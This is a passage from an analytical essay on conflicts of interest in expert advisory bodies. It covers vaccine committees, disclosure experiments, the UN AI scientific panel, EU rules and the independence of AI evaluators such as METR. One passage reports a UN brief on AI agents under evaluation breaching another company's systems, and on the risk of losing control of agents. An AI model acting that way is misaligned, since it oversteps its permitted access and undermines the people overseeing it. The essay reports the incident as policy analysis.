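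Two months later, *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) reported figures for 2000 to 2024. It traced the 97% claim to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. Conflicts were common then, with 43% of members at an average meeting reporting one, but by 2024 this had fallen to 5%. Between 2016 and 2024 the average was 6.2%, or less than one person per meeting, and most of these conflicts involved research funding. Fewer than 1% of members had consulting fees or royalties from an affected company, or shares in one.

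These figures rely on what members reported, so they could miss undeclared ties. They could also overstate the problem, because the CDC's data may include past relationships and others that the agency didn't count as conflicts. Neither uncertainty would bring the recent rate close to 97%. Lurie spent years arguing for stricter rules at the FDA, so he is also unlikely to make excuses for conflicted advisers. He said Kennedy was right about the importance of conflicts but wrong about how common they were on these committees.

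Think Global Health reports that only one of the 17 dismissed members had declared any potential conflicts. She had run vaccine trials and had already recused herself from discussions and decisions about the vaccines related to her research. The secretary had the power to dismiss members, but American Action Forum, a think tank, notes that ethics committees have traditionally judged potential conflicts.

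An accusation can therefore lead to a panel's removal even when declared conflicts are rare and members follow the rules. An AI panel may be more vulnerable because many of its members will have real ties that a critic can point to. Its rules should require a written finding about each person before anyone removes them for a conflict, and should give that person a chance to reply. A minister with the legal power to dismiss the whole panel could still do so, but would find it harder to present a political decision as an ethical one.

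The same rules should apply to the replacements. Kennedy chose the new members, and some had criticized vaccines, which is a bias but not in itself a conflict of interest. If an official replaces an AI panel because of its members' interests, the new members should declare their own on the same form so that people can compare the two groups.

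## Disclosing a conflict: effects on advisers and on those they advise

Researchers could check Kennedy's 97% claim because vaccine advisers had been disclosing their ties for more than two decades. Most policies, however, require disclosure to let the audience discount the advice and to deter advisers from having conflicts, since few people like announcing them.

The first purpose is harder to achieve than it sounds. According to Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, the audience must estimate how much the conflict has influenced the advice, correct for that influence, and also correct for any harm the disclosure itself does.

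### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in a paper also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student was either an adviser or an estimator for the whole session, which ran as follows:

1. The experimenter prepared six jars of coins worth between $10.01 and $27.06. In each round the advisers examined one jar closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30.
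2. Each adviser wrote a suggested value on a report, then gave a private estimate, with a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy.
3. The experimenter shuffled the reports and gave one to each estimator, so estimators didn't know who had advised them.
4. The estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. They didn't know the range of values. They then wrote down their own estimates.
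5. After the last three rounds, everyone learned what the jar was worth. At the end, the experimenter picked one round at random and paid everyone for it, on top of a fixed $7.50.

Estimators earned $5 if they came within 50 cents of the true value, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, so they also earned more when the estimate was accurate. The other two groups had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for an estimate more than $5 above the true value. In one of these groups, a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion disclosed the conflict, while estimators in the other group did not know about it.

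| Average | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. The gap between suggestion and estimate widened by only about $2.50, which could have been due to chance. The estimators' errors grew by about 30%, and their pay fell, though the drop in pay was just short of statistical significance.

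A flaw in the experiment was that inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, because the jars were worth $18.16 on average and most people guessed too low. An estimator who sensibly discounted inflated advice could therefore end up further from the right answer.

Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four real houses in Pittsburgh. People were better at judging house prices than coins, and each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Conflicted advisers again inflated their suggestions, most of all when they had to disclose the conflict. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate.

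Cain, Loewenstein and Moore developed this work in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Sunita Sah, who often works with Cain and Loewenstein, repeated their main house-price study in 2019, and advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict. Sah found that disclosure had little or no effect on how accurate estimators were or how much they discounted the advice, but when she pooled the two studies, estimators earned less with disclosure than without it. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the effect on estimators.

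### Moral licence and strategic exaggeration

Cain and his colleagues proposed two reasons why disclosure makes advisers exaggerate more. The first is strategic exaggeration. An adviser who wants the estimator to write $20, and expects them to subtract $4 from the suggestion, suggests $24. A panel member with disclosed shares in an AI company might call its model "very safe" instead of "probably safe" because they expect readers to tone the claim down.

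The second is moral licence, where advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. A member could feel this without planning to deceive anyone. After declaring the shares, they might check their own judgement less carefully.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used jars of coins, but with advisers who had reputations to protect. They suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. An oversight body can't rely on competition, because it usually has only one panel and its readers can't switch to another.

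### Less trust, more compliance

People sometimes follow advice more after they learn that the adviser has a conflict of interest, even though they trust the advice less. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired strangers in Pittsburgh as advisers and choosers. The chooser knew what prizes each of two dice offered and picked one to roll. Die A was clearly better, and 98% of people in a pilot study preferred it. A conflicted adviser won a prize only if the chooser picked die B.

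When advisers recommended die B, 53% of choosers took it if they didn't know about the adviser's incentive, and 81% took it if the adviser disclosed the incentive and watched them choose. With a top prize of $50, the figures were 36% and 82%. Choosers who knew about the incentive trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable about rejecting it. Once an adviser has said "I gain if you choose B", choosing A means refusing to do the adviser a favour. It can also imply that the adviser is dishonest, a worry the same researchers examined in *Insinuation anxiety*.

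The first of these experiments also gave a hint of moral licence. Advisers whose partners took die B could then roll either die themselves. Of those who had disclosed, 62% chose the better die, compared with 33% of those who had not. Advisers who had not disclosed may have wanted to believe that their advice had been honest. When the researchers raised the stakes, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

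*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a study outside the laboratory in which a researcher offered more than 250 ferry passengers a choice of $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average for completing a survey. When the researcher made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he also said he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did.

The pressure to follow bad advice is weaker when someone other than the adviser discloses the conflict, and when the chooser can reconsider in private. In one die-roll experiment, 92% of choosers followed bad advice after the adviser disclosed the conflict. This fell to 72% when the experimenters disclosed it instead, and to 47% when the adviser also didn't know that the chooser knew about it. In another experiment, 88% followed the advice in front of the adviser, but 50% stuck with it when they could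 reconsider after the adviser had left. Even choosers who decided alone from the start followed bad advice more often with disclosure (59%) than without it (15%).

The groups were small, the prizes were modest, and the researchers deliberately paired strangers. Members of an AI safety panel may be friends, or may need each other's support for a grant next year, so they could find it even harder to reject a colleague's advice. Someone who announces a conflict in meetings, as Karnofsky did, is being candid but may unintentionally add to this pressure. The organiser could instead disclose the conflict in a note beforehand.

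Disclosure can also make an adviser seem more expert. Sah and two colleagues studied men who learned from surgeons that they had prostate cancer. Six months later, 71% of those whose surgeon had admitted a bias towards surgery had chosen it, compared with 26% of the others. In a randomised version of the study, with an actor playing the surgeon, the figures were 74% and 65%, which suggests that much of the difference between the real patients probably had other causes. Even so, when a panel member says "I worked there for five years, so I may be biased", colleagues may mostly notice the five years of experience.

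### Advisers who give up the conflict

None of these advisers could avoid their conflicts. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when advisers can refuse them. Advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a large grid, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of it and earned $5 for an estimate within ten dots.

In the first experiment, advisers had no choice about the conflict, and disclosure backfired as before. Their advice was 29 dots too high on average without disclosure and 92 too high with it. In the second, advisers could choose between $5 for an accurate estimate and $10 for one at least 100 dots too high. Of those who would have to disclose their choice, 33% chose the $10 option and its conflict of interest, compared with 63% of those who would not. People whose advisers had to disclose did better as a result, with 35% coming within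 ten dots of the correct number, compared with 14% of those whose advisers did not.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, gave similar results. 39% of advisers took the conflict without disclosure, and 16% took it with disclosure. Voluntary disclosure worked almost as well, with 23% taking the conflict, but advisees in that group would learn if an adviser had declined to disclose. Most advisers who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons, and in the second experiment refusing it cost them money.

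This is the best evidence in favour of disclosure, but it applies to only some of the ties in AI safety. A researcher can turn down a consulting fee or a seat on a company's advisory board, but can't easily give up a sister at the company or a ten-year friendship. A disclosure rule is therefore likely to discourage researchers from taking new payments much more than from keeping old relationships.

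Having to disclose a conflict can deter people from taking one on only if they know about the rule before they accept the money. An AI oversight body should therefore explain the rule when it appoints members and ask them to report offers before accepting them.

Some field evidence suggests that disclosure deters conflicts of interest. After the District of Columbia required drug companies to disclose their marketing costs, spending on marketing, including gifts to doctors, fell between 2007 and 2010. Sah and Loewenstein couldn't tell whether doctors had refused the gifts or companies had stopped offering them, and the recession may also have cut budgets.

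When people can't avoid a conflict, their profession's culture seems to affect how they respond to disclosing it. In Sah's studies of working advisers, disclosure improved advice where professional norms put clients first and made it worse where the norms favoured profit.

### The peer review trial

Experienced reviewers might use disclosures better than students guessing the value of coins. John, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), using 1,480 papers submitted to the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* between 2014 and 2018. For each paper, software randomly decided whether the first reviewer received the authors' disclosures, then alternated for later reviewers, so reviewers with and without the disclosures scored the same papers. None of the reviewers knew the authors' names, and the editors didn't know about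 the trial.

The main analysis covered the 888 papers that had at least one review of each kind. Reviewers rated each paper's desirability for publication from 1 to 5.

| Papers | Score with disclosures | Score without | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 888 | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| 319 with a declared conflict | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| 115 with commercial funding | 2.88 | 2.85 | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30) |

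John and colleagues found no detectable effect on the overall score. The journal's editors had typically said it would take a difference of about 0.4 points to change their decision, and the confidence interval excludes a drop that large, even for papers with commercial funding.

In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the disclosure remembered seeing it. Reviewers said conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. But when the researchers asked some of them whether the disclosure had affected their written report, 81% answered "not at all".

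Some of this may have been reasonable, since the authors' forms also covered government and university grants, which give little reason for suspicion, and reviewers could judge the methods directly. The journal also gave reviewers no guidance on what to do about a conflict. John and colleagues suggest that editors could send a paper with a serious conflict to an extra reviewer or a specialist in research methods. Likewise, an AI panel's chair who circulates a list of members' shareholdings should tell colleagues what to do with it, such as checking the sources behind a conflicted member's draft.

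Other experts do seem to react to disclosures. A 2023 study by Leuz and colleagues looked at which medical papers a university selected for a digest for family doctors. Disclosing an author's conflict reduced a paper's chance of selection by 7 to 16.5%. People choosing among many papers can easily pass over a conflicted one, whereas a peer reviewer has to judge the paper in front of them.

### Public trust in experts

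Surveys suggest that disclosure makes people trust experts less. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, 2025) asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how much they believed various research findings. They then disclosed a conflict of interest and asked respondents how that changed their answers. Trust fell by 28% on average, and by more among the public than among economists.

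The amount of money made little difference to trust, which fell by 37% when an author had received $10,000 in consulting fees and by 44% when the fees were $1 million. Control over the research mattered more. Trust fell by 52% when a company had supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% when the company had supplied the data but waived that right. An expert who works with a company's private data should therefore disclose who could review or change the results.

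Real patients reacted much less. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and Robertson, 2021) reports a randomised experiment with 1,903 patients at an American hospital. The hospital sent some of them a letter before their appointment disclosing that their doctor had financial ties to industry worth $20,000 or more. Afterwards, 57% knew about the conflict, but the letters had no significant effect on trust or missed appointments.

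Patients may have wanted to keep believing in a doctor they couldn't easily replace. The survey respondents had no such attachment, and the researchers drew their attention to a single conflict, which probably exaggerated its effect. Readers of an AI panel's report will mostly be strangers to its members, so they may react more like the survey respondents, if they see the disclosure at all. In another study, only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a public website listing industry payments.

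Lower trust is the right response to biased advice, but disclosure can also reduce trust in good advice. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) examines this effect, and Sah warns that it may lead people to ignore valuable advice. The prospect of losing trust gives members another reason to hide minor ties, which strengthens the case for random checks on declarations.

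### When disclosure helps

Disclosure is more useful when readers have something to compare the advice with. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A panel member with a conflict is more likely to be sincere but slightly wrong than to be lying, and readers can't tell from a list of shareholdings how far off the advice is. The panel could also publish an assessment by someone without the tie, so that readers can see where the two disagree.

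Disclosures should also state specific amounts, mainly to help whoever manages the conflict. An ethics officer who knows the amounts can let someone with $1,000 in shares take part and recuse someone with $1 million. In the peer review trial, the researchers couldn't classify the funding behind 14% of the declared conflicts, mostly because authors had written vague entries such as "multiple grants". But detail alone may not help ordinary readers. Cain and Moore gave 112 students suggested answers to factual questions that were 50% too high or too low. Some students learned whether the person suggesting the number wanted a high or low answer, while others got only a vague warning. The suggestions influenced all of them, and the specific warnings worked no better than the vague ones.

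People who are told of a conflict also need a chance to act on it. The hospital's patients would have had to find another doctor, but a grantmaking panel can fairly easily ask for another reviewer. The person with the conflict should not decide what happens next, since an adviser who has disclosed may feel that they have done enough.

None of these experiments tested a committee of colleagues, so applying their results to one involves some guesswork. Suppose a funder's four-person panel is considering a $400,000 grant, and one member earned $15,000 last year from advising the applicant. Two days before the meeting, the ethics officer emails the amount to the other three and asks an outside specialist to assess the proposal. The conflicted member answers factual questions in writing and doesn't attend. The others record their scores privately, then discuss the application and may change their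 scores the next day. If the officer can't find a specialist in time, the panel should postpone the decision.

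## Appointing a scientific panel and publishing its members' interests: the United Nations

The United Nations (UN) Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence advises every government, so the UN has to decide how much to tell the public about its members' interests. The panel's 40 members assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They have had to disclose their interests from the start, but the panel's first report, in July 2026, did not include their declarations.

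### How the UN chose the members

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), established the panel. It requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated, including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality. Those who are appointed must keep disclosing while they serve. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve.

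The rule is broader than many because it covers personal interests. The limit on affiliations is less useful. It stops one company from dominating the panel, but 20 AI companies could in theory supply two members each and fill every seat.

The posts are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. More than 2,600 people applied, or about 65 for each seat. Secretary-General António Guterres said in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 people he recommended.

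Some panel members work for companies that develop AI. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, as well as a co-founder of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. Several of the academics have also founded or co-founded AI businesses. The biographies don't mention shares, so readers can't tell which members would gain if a company's value rose.

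Before the appointments, Guterres said at the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that members would serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution, so an employer should not tell a member what to write. But the member still depends on that employer for a salary and may have to explain an unwelcome finding to their manager.

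The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended a stricter approach, in which the experts would have no direct ties to industry or government and industry would have a separate advisory group. With 65 applicants per seat, the UN could probably have found 40 experts without such ties. But it also had to balance regions, genders and disciplines, so some of the people excluded would have been hard to replace. For example, one of the company employees leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya and may know things about using AI in East Africa that few other applicants do.

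Some governments objected to the appointments. Ukraine's representative said that the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The UN's page lists him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. Ukraine's concern about his links to the state was therefore reasonable, even if its description of his job at the bank was too broad. The Inquirer reported that the United States complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. Britain supported the panel but said that trust in its independence was essential to its legitimacy, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

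### Who reads the forms

Resolution 79/325 doesn't assign anyone to review the declarations and contains no recusal rule. The United Nations' *FAQ* presents disclosure and service in a personal capacity as the safeguards of the panel's impartiality, but doesn't explain what happens when someone discloses a serious conflict.

The UN does seem to have had a procedure for candidates. The writer Peter Kahl reports in *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026) that the UN assessed their declarations before nominating them and, where necessary, agreed on remedies, including recusal. This is better than the resolution alone would suggest, but it leaves open who assessed the declarations, what standard they used, and who checks members' new interests now that the panel is at work.

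That last job may fall to the panel's own officers. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed rules. Member states decide the conflict-of-interest rules for the IPCC and a similar body on biodiversity, but the AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write and administer their own.

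An officer with a conflict could therefore help decide how strict the rules should be. To address this, the officers could ask someone outside the panel to review their own declarations, and publish the rules before anyone knows which members they will affect.

The disclosure requirement also does not cover people who help the panel without being members. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that co-chair Yoshua Bengio founded, announced that several members of its community had contributed to the July report, but did not present them as panel members. Resolution 79/325 lets the panel consult outside experts informally, but applies its disclosure rule and its limit of two people per affiliation only to candidates and members. A contributor who drafts text can influence a report as much as a member who comments on it, so the panel should ask both to declare their interests.

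### The criticism from Umeå

A week after the panel released its July report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it in Tech Policy Press. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named the panel's donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which the researchers describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth. But it gave no amounts or conditions, and didn't separate money from help in kind. The researchers added that none of this was evidence that donors or companies had captured the panel.

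Their complaint about the amounts is particularly strong. The General Assembly gave the panel no new budget for its secretariat, and invited governments, foundations and the private sector to support it through "voluntary contributions that are made public". A list of donors would not show how much each one gave. The resolution also does not prevent an AI company from donating to the panel, which would create an institutional conflict even if no member worked for the company.

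The researchers made five proposals:

1. Publish the method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and reaching conclusions.
2. Publish records of the panel's deliberations and its responses to feedback.
3. Present disagreements openly.
4. Publish full declarations for every member and details of every donation, and set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules.
5. Pool the donations, and separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat.

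The fourth proposal would do the most to address conflicts of interest because it combines publishing members' declarations with having someone who can act on them. Publishing the declarations in full could go too far, though, because they also cover personal ties.

Pooling donations would make it harder to link one country's donation to one report, but it would do less to reduce the panel's dependence on large donors. If a single donor supplied 70% of the pool, the panel would still have to worry about losing that donor, which is another reason to publish the amounts.

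The third proposal also matters for conflicts of interest. At the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", according to the United Nations transcript. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) makes a weaker claim, stating in its disclaimer that no member is expected to endorse every point. Either way, readers can't see who disagreed with what. Seeking agreement among 40 people makes it hard for one member to insert a self-serving claim, but may make it easier for one to weaken an unwelcome finding. A published note of dissent would show when a company's employee had objected to a passage about that company.

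The researchers also raised concerns about bias, noticing that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They asked whether governments filter the panel's reports, as governments do with the IPCC's summaries. The UN's FAQ partly answers this by stating that the panel's findings do not need UN review or approval.

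The critics disclosed ties of their own. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press had received grants from the Omidyar Network.

### A brief about one company, and the Byline Times investigation

In September the panel moved from surveying the whole field to examining one company. Its first thematic brief covered an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reported the panel's conclusion that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents.

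A member's employer matters much more for such a brief than for a general survey. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft each have an employee on the panel. The first two compete with OpenAI and could benefit from criticism of it, while Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and could lose from it. Oweke notes that thematic briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel therefore needs its strictest conflict rules for these briefs, which are its quickest publications, and each brief should state what part members played in it if their employers have a stake in its subject.

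Four days after the announcement, Byline Times published an investigation by Ahmed alleging that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies it had assessed. The investigation also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The UN's material confirms that the panel has assessed work by both companies. The September brief was about OpenAI, and Ressa told reporters that the July report included a box on Mythos, an Anthropic model. The claim about donors is harder to check because neither the panel's list of its own funders nor the members' official biographies cover donors to the nonprofits and institutes where members work.

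Suppose an early investor in Anthropic also funds a panel member's nonprofit, a two-step tie like the one between Jaan Tallinn and SaferAI. That tie would matter much more if the member had drafted a passage about Anthropic or a competitor than if they had worked only on education.

The UN's acknowledgement of conflicts doesn't mean that they changed the panel's findings. If Kahl is right that officials assessed the declarations and agreed on recusals before the nominations, they already knew about some conflicts, and denying them would have been strange. But the UN could have published the conflicts and remedies when it nominated the members. By acknowledging the conflicts only after a journalist's investigation, it made an ordinary part of the process look secret.

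### Yoshua Bengio's overlapping roles

Bengio is the world's most cited computer scientist, and governments have good reasons to want his advice. He has held so many posts that the connections between them now deserve attention. Kahl examines these connections in detail, as questions for the institutions rather than accusations against Bengio.

| Role | What he can influence | What is public about conflicts |
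|---|---|---|
| Co-chair of the UN panel | Its reports and, with the other officers, its rules | He must disclose interests; the July report included no individual declarations |
| Chair of the International AI Safety Report; last documented term ended in March 2026 | The report's scope and choice of writers | The government confirmed that it had assessed conflicts over a related contract |
| Adviser to the Alignment Project, a British research-funding programme | The direction and focus of its research | The advisory board does not choose grants |
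| Co-president and founder of LawZero, a nonprofit | Its research, including a project that the Alignment Project funds | The government announced the project and later gave the size of the grant |
| Member of the EU's scientific panel | Advice on enforcing EU law on AI | EU law requires a public declaration |

He also chairs a group that advises Canada's AI Safety Institute.

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the safety of advanced AI. The government's published procedures gave the Chair the final decision on who joined the writing group. In April 2025 the government gave notice that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition, partly because of Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio. The contract had a practical purpose, since the report needed writers who answered to its Chair and Mila could employ them.

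Officials assessed conflicts of interest before awarding the contract, as British procurement law required. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment existed. The minister may be right about the law, but that doesn't explain what harm a summary would do. The government published a detailed register of Ian Hogarth's interests without releasing his contract.

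A second question, in October 2026, concerned the Alignment Project. The programme had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners by February 2026 and funded 60 projects. Bengio leads one of them at LawZero, and the money goes to LawZero, not to him personally. The government answered that LawZero's grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, and that the advisory board had no role in choosing grants or making funding decisions.

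This answers the most obvious concern, that he helped choose his own project. But the question was also about which interests the advisers had declared and what recusal arrangements had applied, and the government didn't address either point. An adviser can affect who gets money without seeing any applications, by suggesting that a programme prioritise the kind of research their own organisation does. The programme opened its first call for applications on the day it announced the board, so advisers could have shaped that call only if officials consulted them beforehand. The government has not disclosed whether officials did.

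Each institution might have managed its own part properly. The procurement officials looked at a contract, the grant reviewers at applications, and the UN at a candidate. None of them necessarily considered how one role affected another, and some of the effects cross borders:

- **Judging his own earlier work.** If the UN panel relies on the International AI Safety Report, Bengio is helping to assess the reliability of a report he chaired. Another member could make that judgement.
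- **Funding for LawZero.** Like the director of any safety nonprofit, Bengio has an indirect interest in the panel's overall verdict on the size of the risk, so someone else should draft it.
- **Reports that share contributors.** Governments may treat agreement between the UN report and the International AI Safety Report as confirmation from two independent sources. It is weaker confirmation if the same chair and people from the same institute worked on both.

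Appointments can also reinforce one another. The UK government mentioned Bengio's seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board when it announced that he would chair the safety report. Kahl points out that a later institution may have relied on an earlier one's judgement or reached its own, and that outsiders can't tell which.

Kahl suggests that each institution consider an expert's other posts when they affect the work it is giving that expert. He doesn't want a global supervisor of expert appointments, and it is hard to see who could fill that role. The UN panel could start by asking every member for a full list of posts, grants and organisations they lead. A reviewer would then consider whether the panel's work could help or harm each organisation involved. If so, the reviewer would ask that organisation what it had already done about the conflict, and record the answer. This might take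 a day for someone with as many roles as Bengio, and a few minutes for most members.

### The European Union's stricter test

The EU has a scientific panel under the AI Act, its main law on AI. According to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), the experts advise the EU's AI Office and national authorities, particularly on implementing and enforcing the Act, and alert the AI Office to emerging risks. Their advice could therefore lead more directly to action against a company than a UN report could, which is a good reason for stricter rules on conflicts of interest.

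Under the European Commission's (2025) rules, experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. Article 68 of the AI Act also requires each expert to draw up a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office to have procedures for managing conflicts.

| | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Size and term | 40 members for three years | 60 members for two years, renewable |
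| Main task | Summarise evidence without recommending policy | Advise on enforcing the AI Act and warn of new risks |
| AI company employees | Allowed, up to two per company | Not allowed |
| Declarations | Required; publication not specified | Required and public |
| Procedures | Left to the panel's officers | Adopted by a majority of the panel with the secretariat's agreement |

The UN panel members who work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce would almost certainly fail the EU's test. The European Commission sought 60 experts who could pass that test, and required 80% of them to come from the EU or the European Free Trade Association. The UN had fewer seats to fill and could recruit worldwide, so a shortage of experts is a weak reason for its more lenient rule. A better reason is that people inside companies know things that academics don't, but the UN could get that knowledge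 by inviting them to give evidence, as the FDA does with guest speakers.

The word "independent" still needs interpretation. It clearly excludes someone on a company's payroll, but it is less clear whether it excludes a professor whose laboratory uses a company's free computing power, or an expert whose husband works there. A strict reading could also exclude an academic with a small business unrelated to frontier AI, such as one that sells crop-monitoring software, because that business may also be a provider of AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), the panel must adopt detailed rules and review them at least every two years, which gives it a chance to settle such cases.

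Bengio's membership of both panels shows the limits of screening experts by employer. He doesn't work for an AI company, so it was reasonable for the EU to appoint him. But asking about employers would not reveal the connections between his public roles, or a donation to an expert's nonprofit from an investor in an AI company.

### Public, summarised or confidential declarations

Tucker and colleagues describe at least three ways international scientific bodies handle declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential and has a standing committee review them.

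Public forms let journalists, researchers and rival experts check what a member has declared. They may also discourage members from taking on new conflicts, as disclosure did in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments. A member can answer an exaggerated accusation by pointing to a form that was public before the dispute began. But some good candidates may refuse to publish their finances for an unpaid job, and readers may distrust a member over a trivial tie. The UN had enough applicants to lose a few, but a small evaluator might not.

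A summary gives readers the relevant facts when they need them. A minister reading the brief on OpenAI has little use for 40 complete forms, but would benefit from a paragraph listing the members with ties to OpenAI, its investors or its competitors, and what each of them did. However, the panel chooses what to include, and could write only that "some members have links to industry". It should therefore have to name the member, the company and the remedy.

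Confidential forms are best for disclosing personal ties, since they protect the privacy of members' partners and friends. The public then has to trust whoever reviews the forms, which is hard if it doesn't know who that is.

An AI panel could combine these approaches. It could publish members' employers, paid work, shareholdings (in broad ranges), other advisory posts and the main donors to any organisation they lead. Each report could then summarise the ties relevant to its subject. Members would give information about partners, relatives, friends and housemates only to a named reviewer from outside the panel.

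Suppose a member earns $20,000 a year from advising one AI company, and her brother works for another. Her public form would list the advisory work and the range her fee falls in. If the panel wrote a brief about her brother's employer, it would say that she had taken no part, but not why. Only the reviewer would need to know about her brother.

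## Keeping evaluators independent of the companies they test

An evaluator usually needs the company's help, whereas a scientific panel can do most of its work from published research. Suppose a nonprofit tests AI models, and none of its staff own shares in an AI company, have friends at one or used to work for one. The nonprofit still can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. If the developer also supplies free computing power and decides which evaluators to invite next time, the nonprofit has a reason not to offend it. Replacing the staff would not remove this conflict because it is institutional.

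### What METR gets from AI companies

METR refuses cash from the companies it tests and publishes a lot about what it does accept. According to METR, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge their customers. It uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering.

Gyges argues that these tokens are worth millions of dollars, and that an organisation that accepts them isn't financially independent. How much this matters depends on how METR uses them. Tokens it uses to test the donor's models are like the desk and documents a company gives its accountants. Tokens for other research save METR money it would otherwise have to raise. Suppose an evaluator spends $8 million a year in cash and also receives $2 million worth of tokens from one company for general research. Without the tokens,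 it would lose a fifth of its resources. Evaluators should therefore publish the value of free tokens by company and by use, as they would for a cash grant.

Access is harder to replace. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's own criteria say that an evaluator shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult, since a team that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers depends on the company for as long as the assessment lasts. Gyges points out that Anthropic could also remove the team. The evaluators already know this, so it could influence them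 without Anthropic making a threat.

Companies can also influence what an evaluator publishes. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it drafted a summary that Anthropic could then review and edit. METR approved the final text. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

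METR had more freedom in its next large project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the study, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment and used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data.

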